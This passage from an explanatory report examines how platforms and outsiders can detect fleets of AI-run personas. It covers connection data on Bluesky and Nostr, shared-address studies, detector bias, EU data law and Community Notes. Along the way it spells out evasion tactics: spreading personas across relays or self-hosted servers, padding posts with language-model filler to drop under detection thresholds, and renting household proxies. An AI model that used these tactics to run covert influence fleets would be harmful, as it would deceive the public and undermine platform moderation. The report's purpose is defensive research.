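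The company Bluesky runs the data servers for most accounts and its own moderation service, so it can use connection data much as Meta does. One tool in its moderation software finds accounts that share "threat signatures" with a given account (Bluesky's *tools.ozone.signature.findRelatedAccounts*), and another compares the signatures of two or more accounts (Bluesky's *tools.ozone.signature.findCorrelation*). Neither tool's description defines a signature, though addresses and device traits are obvious candidates.

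An independent labeller has no such records. If someone ran 500 personas on Bluesky's own data servers from one address, the company could link them immediately, but the labeller would see 500 seemingly unrelated handles. If the same person ran the personas on a private data server, even the company would see only that server's address.

Bluesky's published limit for its own data servers lets one address open 100 accounts every five minutes, or 28,800 a day. The limit protects the servers from overload but does little against Sybils, so Bluesky presumably relies on other checks to stop mass registration.

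### Nostr: every relay the author contacts

On Nostr, Ana has no home server. Her identity is a public key, and her app signs each post with the matching private key and sends it to several relays. Nostr's relays differ from Bluesky's. *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (2024) explains that they store posts, hand them out on request, and communicate only with users, never with one another.

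Each relay that Ana's app contacts therefore sees her address. Foundation's *Privacy on Nostr* warns that a relay could use the address to link several identities that one person keeps separate. That is a privacy risk for Ana, but it would also help a relay find a fleet.

A relay cannot always be sure that the address sending a post belongs to the holder of the key that signed it. The signature proves who wrote the post, but anyone can send a copy to another relay, which then sees the copier's address. Operators of Monero spy nodes have the same difficulty with payments. Some Nostr relays remove the doubt by requiring users to log in with their key, which gives the relay cryptographic proof linking the key to the address (Join Nostr, 2026, *Private Relay Connections*).

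Nostr thus exposes connection data to more parties than Mastodon or Bluesky does, but each relay gets data only on the clients that connect to it. If an operator sends different personas to different relays, each relay has data on only part of the fleet. A relay that detects a fleet can refuse its posts, but the other relays will keep distributing them.

### Why servers can't just share the addresses

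| Party | Receives Ana's address? | Can link it to her account? |
|---|---|---|
| Mastodon home server | Yes | Yes |
| Other Mastodon servers | No | No |
| Bluesky data server | Yes | Yes |
| Bluesky relay | No | No |
| Bluesky App View | Only if her app contacts it directly | Not from the request alone |
| Independent Bluesky labeller | No | No |
| Nostr relay that she posts to | Yes | Probably, and with proof if she logs in |
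| Nostr relay that gets a copy from someone else | No | No |

Most parties that have to judge Ana's account know only an overlay identifier (a handle or a key). Having her home server attach her network address to each post would not solve this, because only the party at the other end of a connection can check the address. Everyone else would have to trust the server, and an attacker's server could attach a different household address to every persona at no cost.

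Sharing IP addresses would also expose honest users, even if servers hashed the addresses first. There are so few IPv4 addresses that an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and match each hash to its address. Adding a secret to the hash would prevent this, but servers could compare hashes only if they all used the same secret, and any attacker running one of those servers would know it.

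Trusted servers could still share information about a suspected fleet. This would help against an operator who spreads accounts over several well-run servers, but not against one who owns the servers.

### Counting servers instead of accounts

Other parties can at least see which server an account uses. A Mastodon handle includes the server's name, and a Bluesky account's public identity record lists its data server. A defender can therefore limit or block all the accounts on a server as a group, as a defender in Bitcoin can with an address range.

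When Bluesky first let people host their own data in February 2024, its relay accepted at most 10 accounts per self-hosted server. It also stopped collecting from a server after 1,500 events in an hour or 10,000 in a day, according to Bluesky's *Early Access Federation for Self-Hosters* (2024). Until May, server owners also had to register with a contact email. The company planned to raise the limits for servers as it came to trust them.

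The current limits on events are the same for new servers, but Bluesky's list of limits no longer includes a cap on accounts, only a limit of five new accounts per second. A cap may still exist, because *fork of indigo with slightly nicer lexgen*, a copy of Bluesky's relay code, has a default of 100 active accounts per new server and treats Bluesky's own servers as trusted. Relay operators can change that default.

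Suppose a server costs $5 a month, an invented price. Under the cap of 10 personas per server, a fleet of 1,000 needs 100 servers, or $500 a month. Under a cap of 100, it needs 10 servers, or $50. The cheapest 1,000 personas in the earlier cost table came to $343 a month, mostly for household connections, which accounts on the operator's own servers don't need. Self-hosting is therefore more expensive than renting proxies under the stricter cap and much cheaper under the looser one. Even $500 may be too high an estimate, because one machine can serve many hostnames. To stop operators from getting around the cap this way, a relay would have to group servers by registered domain or address.

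The limits on events mainly stop bulk spam and would hardly restrict such a fleet. If a server hosts 100 personas, a limit of 10,000 events a day allows each of them a total of 100 posts, likes and follows, and few people do that much.

If an operator self-hosts a hundred accounts on an unknown data server, they look related to anyone who checks, including labellers, who can't see IP addresses. On Bluesky's own servers, the same accounts would be among millions of others, but the company would see the IP addresses they connect from.

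Servers vary as much in size as autonomous systems do, so defenders can't set a single cap that suits them all. *declarative relay deployment on hetzner* reports that an independent relay was connected to about 2,800 data servers. Some have one honest owner, while Bluesky's have millions of users between them. Blocking a large server to stop a few spammers would cut off everyone else who uses it.

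### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky's best-documented problems have involved fake and stolen accounts on the main service. In late 2024, as the network grew quickly, researcher Alexios Mantzarlis found that 44 of the 100 most-followed named people on Bluesky had at least one impersonator. ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* reports that Bluesky removed about two-thirds of the impersonating accounts within two weeks. It also describes AI bots whose posts were fairly harmless at the time.

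Influence campaigns came later. Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts in 2025 for suspected influence operations, most likely run from Russia, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky issues its first transparency report* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Bluesky blocks 8526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state linked activity*, gives a total of 8,526 for the year from May 2025, including 4,907 since January 2026. Subtracting the 4,907 leaves exactly 3,619, so the larger total almost certainly includes the accounts from the transparency report.

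Many of the campaigns hijacked existing accounts instead of opening new ones. A stolen account has a real history and real followers, and if it is on one of Bluesky's trusted servers, a cap on new servers doesn't affect it. The data server may detect a login from an unfamiliar address or device, but everyone else has to wait for the account to post something out of character. Bluesky usually deleted these accounts within hours of their first such post, after an average of about 50 views, which suggests it found them well before most users could have reported them. These figures cover only the accounts it caught.

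### What outsiders get from centralised platforms

Researchers who study X or Facebook from outside are in much the same position as a Bluesky labeller. Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that only platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. The Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

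Platforms often gave outside researchers the posts from removed accounts. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes. Researchers could measure this themselves, and they also found related activity on Reddit, where Twitter had no access. But they had to trust Twitter's technical evidence that the accounts belonged together.

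DiResta also points out that Twitter might be confident from technical signals that a network operated from China, but still not know who ran it or whether the government directed it. X's takedown last August raised the same questions.

Another route is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public, under detailed rules in force since 29 October 2025. The Article doesn't rule out connection records, but a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would threaten its security or reveal trade secrets.

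To test whether 40 suspicious accounts have one operator, it would help a researcher to know how many addresses and devices the accounts share, and how often 40 randomly chosen accounts share as many. A platform could provide these numbers without revealing the addresses themselves, which the researcher may not need. Applying for the data takes time, though, so it is more useful for checking a platform's past findings than for stopping a campaign before an election.

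Even public data can be difficult to access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The act's rules for very large platforms apply only to those with at least 45 million users in the EU, so they don't cover Bluesky, which had 41.41 million users worldwide at the end of 2025 (Bluesky, 2026).

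### X's country labels

In November 2025, X began to show everyone the country or region where it believes each account is based, which it works out from data that only X holds. Users soon found popular accounts about American politics that were labelled as based in other countries.

The labels had errors from the start. X warned that recent travel, a temporary move or a VPN could change the country shown. Within days, it withdrew a separate field showing the country where an account was opened, because the data was unreliable for older accounts.

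A label can also make a fake account more convincing. Meta found Iranian personas using North American connections. On X, those personas might well have carried labels that supported their claims to live in the United States.

Like signs of a distant proxy, the labels are probably most useful for groups, since a single account that claims to be an Ohio voter but has a foreign label may belong to someone on holiday. Because each label covers a whole country, the labels on 35 accounts can cast doubt on where their owners live but can't show that the accounts share an operator.

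### Inferring coordination from public posts

Outsiders lack connection data, so they look for coordination in what accounts do publicly. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues proposed a general framework for this. It works much like the earlier six-account example, but links accounts by unexpectedly similar behaviour, such as shared hashtags or posting times, instead of shared addresses.

An operator can easily change hashtags, so the framework works better on overlap the operator needs, such as a hundred personas all following one account. SynchroTrap relied on Facebook's internal records to find such overlap, but Bluesky's firehose makes likes and follows public, so any labeller could run a similar search. A persona's server can give a post a false timestamp, but the labeller can record when the post arrived.

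Antonakaki and Ioannidis used Pacheco and colleagues' approach in their Telegram experiment. For each pair of channels *i* and *j*, they counted the matching messages *c* and adjusted for how much each channel posts:

*w* = *c* / √(*nᵢnⱼ*)

Here *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of *w*. Without the adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

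The formula helps explain why the detector of similar meanings found loud campaigns but not quiet ones. In the loud campaigns, each channel published ten ordinary posts and four campaign posts a day. If every campaign post matches one post from each of the other campaign channels, *w* is 4/14, or 0.29, and the score is about 1.4. With one campaign post a day, *w* falls to 1/11 and the score to 0.45. In a week of real data, the median genuine channel scored 0.14 and one in ten scored above 0.44. A loud campaign channel would therefore stand out, but a quiet one would score about the same as the most repetitive genuine channels.

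Publishing more ordinary posts has the same effect, and a language model can supply them cheaply. A channel that published 46 of them a day alongside its four campaign posts would score only 0.4.

Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns affects some honest channels more than others. In the hardest test, the threshold that caught 80 per cent of campaign channels wrongly flagged 30 per cent of alternative-geopolitics channels and 27 per cent of Iran-aligned ones, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector based on shared wording had a different bias, and during the Iran–Israel war it flagged 62.5 per cent of Israeli channels, though that was only five out of eight. A platform that acted on either detector alone would in effect punish some political communities for repeating themselves.

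Such communities may have no hidden operator. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Disinformation* that apparent coordination can arise spontaneously, for instance when many people respond to the same event. Since outsiders usually can't verify intent directly, they recommend gathering several kinds of evidence.

People persuaded by a campaign are especially easy to mistake for its members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated this by letting some AI-run channels that represented genuine ones read the campaign's posts. Over a week, those channels repeated its claims in a total of 24 to 50 posts, while channels that never saw the campaign repeated none. The detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 to 70 channels, of which 6 to 11 had repeated the claims. Real channels surely pose the same problem, though the numbers will differ because the simulated channels were far more alike.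 Login records could help, because a persuaded reader still connects from their own home.

Outsiders also have few confirmed fleets on which to train a detector. *FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, 2026) addresses this by splitting each account's history into parts and treating the parts as separate accounts with the same owner. A model trained on pairs of these parts learns which habits persist from one part to another, and can then look for the same habits across different accounts. It outperformed earlier methods at finding Wikipedia sockpuppets (an editor's secret extra accounts) and bots on Twitter. On one Twitter collection, training with 5 per cent of the usual labels gave results within 1 per cent of those from the full set. The method depends on an operator's habits carrying over from one account to the next, which is less certain when a separate AI agent runs each persona.

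## Honest users who share an address

Meta and X can see which accounts log in from the same address, but strangers often share an address. A rule against sharing therefore hurts honest users, some far more than others, because the number of people behind an address depends largely on where they live and how they get online.

### How strangers come to share an address

Carrier-grade NAT can put thousands of an internet provider's customers behind one address. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, gives the example of several people in one apartment building whose provider sends all their requests through a single address. Universities and workplaces often do the same on their own networks. During a student election or a strike, hundreds of people there may suddenly post about the same thing from the same address,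 as a fleet would.

Other people share addresses by choice. A VPN sends many customers' traffic out through a small set of addresses. Tor users reach ordinary websites through at most a few thousand exit relays, and privacy relays such as Apple's send some of a device's traffic through shared addresses. Some of these people want privacy, but others need such a service to post about politics safely or to reach the platform at all.

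A household proxy sends an AI persona's posts from the same address as a family's own traffic. If the family's internet provider uses carrier-grade NAT, much of the neighbourhood may share that address too. Banning the address would lock out the family and any neighbours who share it, while the persona's operator could rent another for a tiny fraction of a cent.

### How much traffic comes from crowded addresses

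In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) used the logs of a content delivery network, a company that serves web pages from computers near the reader, to estimate how common large-scale address sharing is. A single household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly every day. They split each address's hourly requests over three weekdays into sine waves, and counted the address as massively shared if the strongest wave repeated every 24 hours and the three strongest together fitted the data well (an R² above 0.7). When they added up traffic from addresses that each served one household, they needed between 45 and 160 addresses to pass this test.

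In July 2025, 41 per cent of IPv4 requests came from massively shared addresses, which made up only 1.6 per cent of active addresses. Their share of requests was 29 per cent in Europe and 32 per cent in North America, but more than half in Africa and Asia. In Somalia and Guatemala it was 97 per cent. The worldwide share rose from 36 per cent in January 2024 to 45 per cent in October 2025.

The 1.6 per cent is less certain than the 41 per cent. In networks that give each household its own address, the test still labelled up to about 2 per cent of addresses as massively shared. Some of those may have been shared, for instance by a business, but if most were errors, similar errors could make up much of the 1.6 per cent. Such errors would affect the traffic figure less, because a home sends far fewer requests than an address that serves hundreds of customers.

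IPv6 has enough addresses that customers don't need to share them, and only 5.6 per cent of IPv6 requests came from massively shared ranges. But one large American provider puts many mobile customers in the same /64, which a defender would normally treat as one household. RFC 9977, a specification from May 2026, gives providers a way to publish such details so that defenders don't have to guess, but Hsu and colleagues say it isn't clear how many providers will use it. In Africa, where sharing is most common, less than a fifth of massively shared IPv4 traffic came from customers who also had IPv6.

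### Cloudflare's study of carrier-grade NAT

A platform has to recognise crowded addresses before it can treat them more gently. In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed explained how Cloudflare does this. A web request doesn't show whether it passed through carrier-grade NAT, so they first had to collect addresses whose type they could establish in other ways.

Giotsas and Fayed identified some carrier-grade NAT addresses by their public names, because some providers include abbreviations such as "cgnat" in them. They also had more than 9,000 measurement devices on networks around the world each trace the route to its own public address. If the route passed through an address range reserved for carrier-grade NAT, the provider was probably using it. They found VPN and proxy addresses in public directories and by subscribing to VPN services. In total they had over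 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses that each served a single customer.

They then trained a classifier on the traffic from each address and from the /24 around it. It relied mainly on how varied the traffic was, since a thousand people use many kinds of device and visit unrelated websites, whereas a busy bot's traffic tends to be repetitive. The classifier was right 98 per cent of the time on addresses from /24s that weren't in its training data. It may do worse with providers that leave no public trace of carrier-grade NAT, because the researchers had fewer ways to label those providers' addresses. Most of its mistakes were VPN and proxy addresses that it misclassified as carrier-grade NAT, usually in ranges that also served ordinary broadband customers. Household proxies are in those same ranges, so the classifier would be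 least helpful against the connections that a careful operator rents.

Cloudflare's customers can limit how many requests their websites accept from one address. Addresses behind carrier-grade NAT hit these limits three times as often as others, probably because more people share each one. Their traffic looked no more automated. The median share of requests from bots was 4.8 per cent behind carrier-grade NAT and 4.7 per cent elsewhere, and the mean was lower behind it (7 per cent against 13.1). The comparison understates how many people are affected, since a limit on one crowded address can slow down hundreds of them.

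Giotsas and Fayed found the heaviest reliance on carrier-grade NAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African providers also seemed to put more customers behind each address. Organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large IPv4 blocks decades ago, and countries that came online later have had fewer addresses to use. The study doesn't break down the rate limits by region, but African users very probably run into more of them.

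### Abusive accounts among ordinary ones at Facebook

Li and Freeman, in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, studied the same problem using large random samples of requests to Facebook from logged-in users in early 2020. They compared ordinary users with accounts that Facebook had labelled as abusive.

On a single day, only a third of IPv4 addresses had just one user, compared with 95 per cent of IPv6 addresses. One IPv4 address had 830,000 users in a week. Of the IPv4 addresses with at least one abusive account, 73 per cent also had more than ten ordinary users, and only 3.4 per cent had none. On IPv6, 63 per cent of the addresses with an abusive account had no ordinary users.

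However, abusive accounts rarely shared an address with each other. Almost three-quarters of the IPv4 addresses that had any abusive accounts had just one abusive account. A cap of a few accounts per address would therefore have missed most of these accounts and turned away many ordinary people.

Li and Freeman then simulated a simple defence in which Facebook would act against everyone who used an address that abusive accounts had used the day before. One version covered every such address, and the other covered only those where abusive accounts made up more than 10 per cent of users.

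| Addresses or ranges acted on | Abusive accounts caught | Ordinary users affected |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address, any abusive account | 65.8% | 27.1% |
| IPv4 address, over 10% abusive | 9.7% | 0.16% |
| IPv6 address, any abusive account | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| IPv6 address, over 10% abusive | 13.0% | 0.01% |
| IPv6 /64, any abusive account | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| IPv6 /64, over 10% abusive | 19.8% | 0.2% |

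On IPv4, the defence either affected more than a quarter of ordinary users or missed nine-tenths of abusive accounts. It worked better on IPv6 because so few strangers share an IPv6 address. The few heavily shared addresses were also easy to identify, since AT&T's mobile network alone had 96 per cent of the IPv6 addresses with more than 10,000 users.

These results may not apply to AI personas. Facebook caught the vast majority of the abusive accounts within a day of their becoming active, so the study mostly describes short-lived accounts. A persona kept for months has more time to return to the same address. Large-scale sharing has also grown quickly since 2020, so the IPv4 figures have probably got worse.

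### What a 2 per cent error rate does to a million users

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, belong to fleets. A rule that flags 80 per cent of the fleet accounts and 2 per cent of the other 990,000 produces 8,000 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones, so 71 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to honest people.

In the same example, Li and Freeman's results imply that a platform acting on every IPv4 address with at least one abusive account would catch 6,580 fleet accounts and affect about 268,000 honest ones. If everyone used IPv6 and the platform acted only on addresses where more than 10 per cent of accounts were abusive, it would catch 1,300 fleet accounts and affect 99 honest ones. The second rule is precise enough to use, but it misses 87 per cent of the fleet accounts.

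An average error rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose a tenth of the 990,000 honest users are behind carrier-grade NAT and receive nine-tenths of the wrong flags, because the rule looks for shared addresses. Then 17,820 of these 99,000 people are flagged, or 18 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent of the other honest users. A platform that tested the rule only in Germany or the United States might never notice this difference.

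### What EU law allows

In the EU, a platform's freedom to keep and compare addresses depends partly on whether they count as personal data. In the leading case, Patrick Breyer tried to stop German federal websites from storing visitors' addresses. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016) that a changing IP address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means to identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. But the operator may have a legitimate interest in storing addresses to protect the site against cyberattacks, unless the visitor's rights outweigh it.

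That judgment applied a 1995 directive, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it, has the same legitimate-interest ground. Its preamble lists network security and fraud prevention as examples of legitimate interests, provided the use of the data is strictly necessary. A search for mass-produced scam accounts easily fits these examples. A search for people who coordinate political posts is harder to justify, because it can reveal who lives or organises with whom, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data about political opinions. The regulation also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but sets no fixed period for addresses. This limit makes slow fleets harder to find, since a platform may need months of logins to notice that two careful accounts have shared several addresses.

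A social network can hardly argue that its login addresses are anonymous, because it stores them with accounts that often include a name and phone number. It is less clear whether the addresses are still personal data once the network gives them to someone else, such as a researcher. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. The agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors about the transfer, because that duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected the data.

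Before sharing its records, a platform could therefore replace each address with a random code, which is harder to reverse than an ordinary hash, and keep the key to itself. But data protection law can apply again if the recipient passes the data to someone who can identify the people, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* points out.

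Germany's highest civil court has asked the Court of Justice when an IP address counts as personal data. The case involves someone who used software to visit websites that load fonts from Google, so that each visit sent the visitor's address to Google. The visitor then sent more than 100,000 letters demanding €170 for the breach of privacy. According to PPC Land's *German court asks EU to clarify IP address data protection rules*, one question is whether an address is personal data whenever anyone could identify the visitor, or only when the sender or the recipient could. Another is whether a theoretical legal route to the visitor's name is enough. A broad definition on both points would make it difficult for platforms to share addresses, even to find a fleet that operates on several of them.

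New legislation could also change the answer. The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that it depends on what each holder can reasonably find out. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

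### Milder responses and more than one signal

A platform can reduce the harm by asking flagged users for an extra check instead of banning them. In the example with 27,800 flags, suppose that 95 per cent of honest users and 20 per cent of fleet accounts pass the check. The platform then removes 6,400 fleet accounts and 990 honest ones, instead of 8,000 and 19,800. The result depends heavily on the check. If AI agents can pass the check as easily as people, it mostly inconveniences honest users. Requiring a new phone number costs a fleet operator a few cents but may shut out someone who has only one phone.

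A delay is gentler still. The platform could let a flagged account post but wait a week before recommending its posts to strangers. This would hurt a spammer who expects to lose the account tomorrow, but it would barely affect someone preparing for an election next year.

Any action against an address itself should be brief. Li and Freeman found that two-thirds of the pairings of a user with an IPv4 address that they saw on one day hadn't appeared in the previous 27 days, so a long ban would soon fall on different people. They also suggest stricter rate limits for IPv6 addresses, because fewer than 0.2 per cent of them had more than three users in a day, compared with 29.3 per cent of IPv4 addresses.

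Requiring a second signal helps more than any of this if the signals are independent. Suppose the platform acts only on accounts that also fail a second test, which again catches 80 per cent of fleet accounts and 2 per cent of honest ones. Correct flags fall from 8,000 to 6,400, but wrong flags from 19,800 to 396.

Signals from the same source won't work nearly as well. Customers of one mobile provider may share an address, a phone prefix and a popular cheap handset, so an honest person who fails one test is more likely to fail the next. If a quarter of the wrongly flagged users also failed the second test, 4,950 would still be flagged. It is better to pair a shared address with a signal the provider doesn't influence, such as whether the accounts all follow the same obscure pages.

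### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

Another approach is to count people instead of addresses, without identifying them. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a digital credential that a person can use a fixed number of times. The site can check that each use is valid, but can't link it to the person's other uses or to the moment they received the credential.

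For example, a phone company might issue one credential to each subscriber, and a platform might let each credential open three accounts. To open an account, the subscriber's phone combines a secret in the credential with the platform's name and a counter to produce a tag. The counter has only three permitted values, so a fourth attempt would have to repeat an earlier tag, and the platform would reject it. A thousand strangers behind one address could open three accounts each without affecting one another. An operator who wanted 1,000 personas would need 334 subscriptions, however many addresses they rented.

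The limit is only as good as the phone company's checks, so the company becomes the kind of authority that Douceur thought a large system needed. The privacy also hinders investigators. If a platform catches one persona, it can't use the credential to find the other two opened with the same subscription. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a proposal to use these credentials for automated clients, acknowledges that the credentials make lists of banned users impossible.

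The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, took up the idea in October 2025, on condition that cryptographers review it. The working group dropped it on 22 July 2026, according to the published history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had failed to develop an attractive version that would prevent even someone with a quantum computer from linking uses. The draft expired in September, and the group is now focusing on alternatives that can offer that protection.

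## Applying the peer-to-peer rules to a platform's accounts

A Bitcoin node can work without ever identifying which of its peers are Sybils, because it needs only one honest peer to receive the real ledger. If an attacker owns half the addresses the node has stored and the node picks ten at random, the chance that all ten belong to the attacker is about 0.1 per cent. A platform that bans accounts has a harder task, because it has to judge every account.

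| | Node choosing peers | Platform banning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce resource | Addresses in separate ranges or networks | Addresses, devices, phone numbers, and time to build an audience |
| Who sees it | Each node, for its own connections | The platform, for every login |
| Decision | Which few peers to use | Whether each account may stay |
| Cost of an error | Usually nothing, since another honest peer will do | A person loses an account, or a fake keeps one |

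An honest node that one client turns away can also try thousands of others, which keep their own tables and may follow different rules. For example, ProbeLab's *libp2p Kademlia DHT Configuration Parameters* lists the limit of three table entries per /16 only for the Go version of libp2p, the networking library that IPFS uses. Someone banned from Facebook, by contrast, has no equivalent site to join with the same friends on it.

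### A cap on accounts per range

The caps from file-sharing networks are far too low for a platform to copy directly. IPv4 has 65,536 /16 ranges, so a cap of three accounts per /16 would allow fewer than 200,000 accounts worldwide. KAD's cap of ten per /24 would allow about 168 million, still far too few for a service the size of Facebook. The low cap works in KAD because each client's table holds only a small sample of the network.

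A platform would therefore need a much looser cap, which would let most fleets through. With a cap of 1,000 accounts per /24, the 1,259 accounts in the Israeli network that Meta removed would have fitted into two ranges. A cap on new accounts per day is more useful because it can slow down someone who opens half a million with a script, but it does little about accounts that already exist.

### A penalty for crowded addresses

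GossipSub's penalty, which grows with the square of the excess over a threshold, fails in a different way, because it can punish ordinary users who share an address. If 300 customers of a mobile provider shared an address and commented on the same football match, each would lose 420,500 points under the default settings, far more than good behaviour could make up for. A platform could raise the threshold for addresses that are always busy, but an operator could still stay under it by spreading accounts across more addresses.

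Because the penalty falls on everyone at an address, an attacker could also use it to silence other people. The operator of an honest node can move it to another host, but most people can't choose who shares their provider's address. An attacker with a proxy in one household might be able to bury the posts of neighbours who share its address. The formula could still help a platform decide which addresses to investigate, such as a normally quiet one that suddenly has many accounts.

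### Limiting influence without naming fakes

Researchers distinguish Sybil detection, which labels accounts as honest or fake, from Sybil tolerance, which limits what an attacker gains from fakes. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) surveys both kinds. *MeritRank* (2022), which proposes a reputation system for decentralised networks, points out that detection assumes Sybils behave differently from honest participants, which isn't always true. That assumption is even less likely to hold for AI personas, whose operators want them to behave like everyone else.

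A platform can make most decisions about popularity without ruling on any individual account. Suppose 40 accounts like a post, and the platform thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that one person runs them all. If it bans accounts only when it is 95 per cent sure, it does nothing, and all 40 likes count. It could instead count them as 12.7 likes, the expected number of people behind the accounts (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 1). If the suspicion is wrong, 40 real people lose about two-thirds of their weight in one ranking, but keep their accounts, followers and posts.

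This is why requiring independent support seems to be the best peer-to-peer rule for a platform to borrow. Schroeder and colleagues make a related proposal, that platforms discount synthetic engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. They argue that a crowd's judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently, and that a fleet can fake a consensus by liking posts as well as by writing them. To follow their proposal, a platform must still know which engagement is synthetic. It can count independent sources without knowing this, because ten flatmates sharing an internet connection are treated the same as ten personas sharing one.

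How far a platform has to reduce a fleet's influence depends on the decision the fleet is trying to influence. Mohaisen and Kim note that an attacker needs to outnumber honest voters to win a majority vote, but can attack a recommendation system with fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of its honest users. For a system with 9,000 honest users, that would be 90 fake accounts.

### Rules that already require diverse support

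File-sharing programs took small steps in this direction. According to the release notes for *eMule 0.49a*, eMule has been able since May 2008 to show how many different publishers have announced a file, as a slightly more trustworthy sign of how common the file is. In 2009 aMule adopted eMule's rule that a reply to a KAD routing query may contain at most two addresses from the same subnet, which stops nodes in a crowded subnet from filling a reply but lets them stay in the network.

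Web search had the same problem with links, since anyone can build a hundred sites that recommend one another. One ranking method from the early 2000s listed a page only if at least two unaffiliated expert pages linked to it. It treated two sites as affiliated if their IP addresses were in the same /24 or their names had the same distinctive part. The address test is very close to a peer-to-peer address rule, and a site lost only some of its ranking when the method made a mistake.

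Digg, a site where users vote news stories onto the front page, applied the idea to people. In January 2008 it began to require "diversity" among a story's voters, apparently judged by how much they usually disagreed (BetaNews' *Digg overhauls its definition of 'popular' articles* (2008)). One story then needed 156 votes to reach the front page, when fewer than 100 would have been enough a week earlier (Search Engine Land's *Digg Updates Algorithm*). An outside analysis found that front-page promotions fell by 38 per cent (Search Engine Roundtable's *Digg's Algorithm Cut Front Page Promotions by 38%* (2008)). The drop doesn't show how many of the missing stories would have been promoted by organised voting. Some may have interested only a narrow group, and Search Engine Roundtable's writer complained that Digg had become less focused on technology.

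Digg's later history shows what can happen when a platform relies on finding fake accounts. It relaunched in open beta in January 2026 and closed two months later (PC Gamer, 2026). The chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, and that "None of it was enough" (Pulse 2.0's *Digg*). Reuters reported that Digg also closed partly because it had failed to find a place in the market against established platforms.

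Other proposals use friendships as the scarce resource. In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues presented SumUp, which passes votes along the links of a trust network. With high probability, an attacker can cast no more bogus votes than there are links between honest users and the attacker's accounts. A thousand Sybils with 20 such links between them would get about 20 votes. But SumUp assumes no Sybils are close to the user collecting the votes, and it gives people with several links a reason to create extra accounts. In *Iolaus*, Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove worked on the same problem for sites such as Yelp. One remedy is to weight votes so that a person's accounts together have no more influence than a single account.

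Both approaches depend on links with honest users being hard to get. At WeChat, most malicious accounts had made friends before anyone put them to use. If each of 1,000 personas persuades one real person to connect with it, SumUp's limit rises to 1,000 votes.

### Community Notes

The largest current system of this kind is Community Notes, through which volunteers add context to misleading posts. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, Meta's system looks for agreement among people who normally disagree, and ignores a contributor's ratings until they have submitted ten. It identifies these people from their rating history alone, without using connection data.

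*Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that this approach has some built-in resistance to fakes, because adding votes from one side achieves little. But a coordinated group could still fabricate agreement between the two sides, since accounts with different opinions can have the same owner. The AI agents of the Israeli company IntelEye, for example, reportedly posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. A test of viewpoints may treat agreement between such accounts as unusually good evidence of consensus. A thousand real supporters of one party would fail the same test, even though nobody directs them.

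Requiring agreement from both sides also gives each side something like a veto. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while barely affecting the rest. Between 5 and 20 per cent of raters was enough, depending on how polarised the others were. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's assumptions as closely as possible, which should have made the test easy for the algorithm. But X and Meta also have separate protections against abuse, so the live systems may hold up better.

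The rule also holds back notes from honest contributors. X has released almost two million notes for download, and the vast majority never appeared on a post, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has considered them. The paper proposes going further by publishing a note once it has the kind of evidence that was enough for earlier notes, however few ratings it has.

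A rule for trending posts could avoid the veto by counting only support. A fleet could then withhold its own likes from a post, but couldn't cancel anyone else's.

### Raising the bar for everyone

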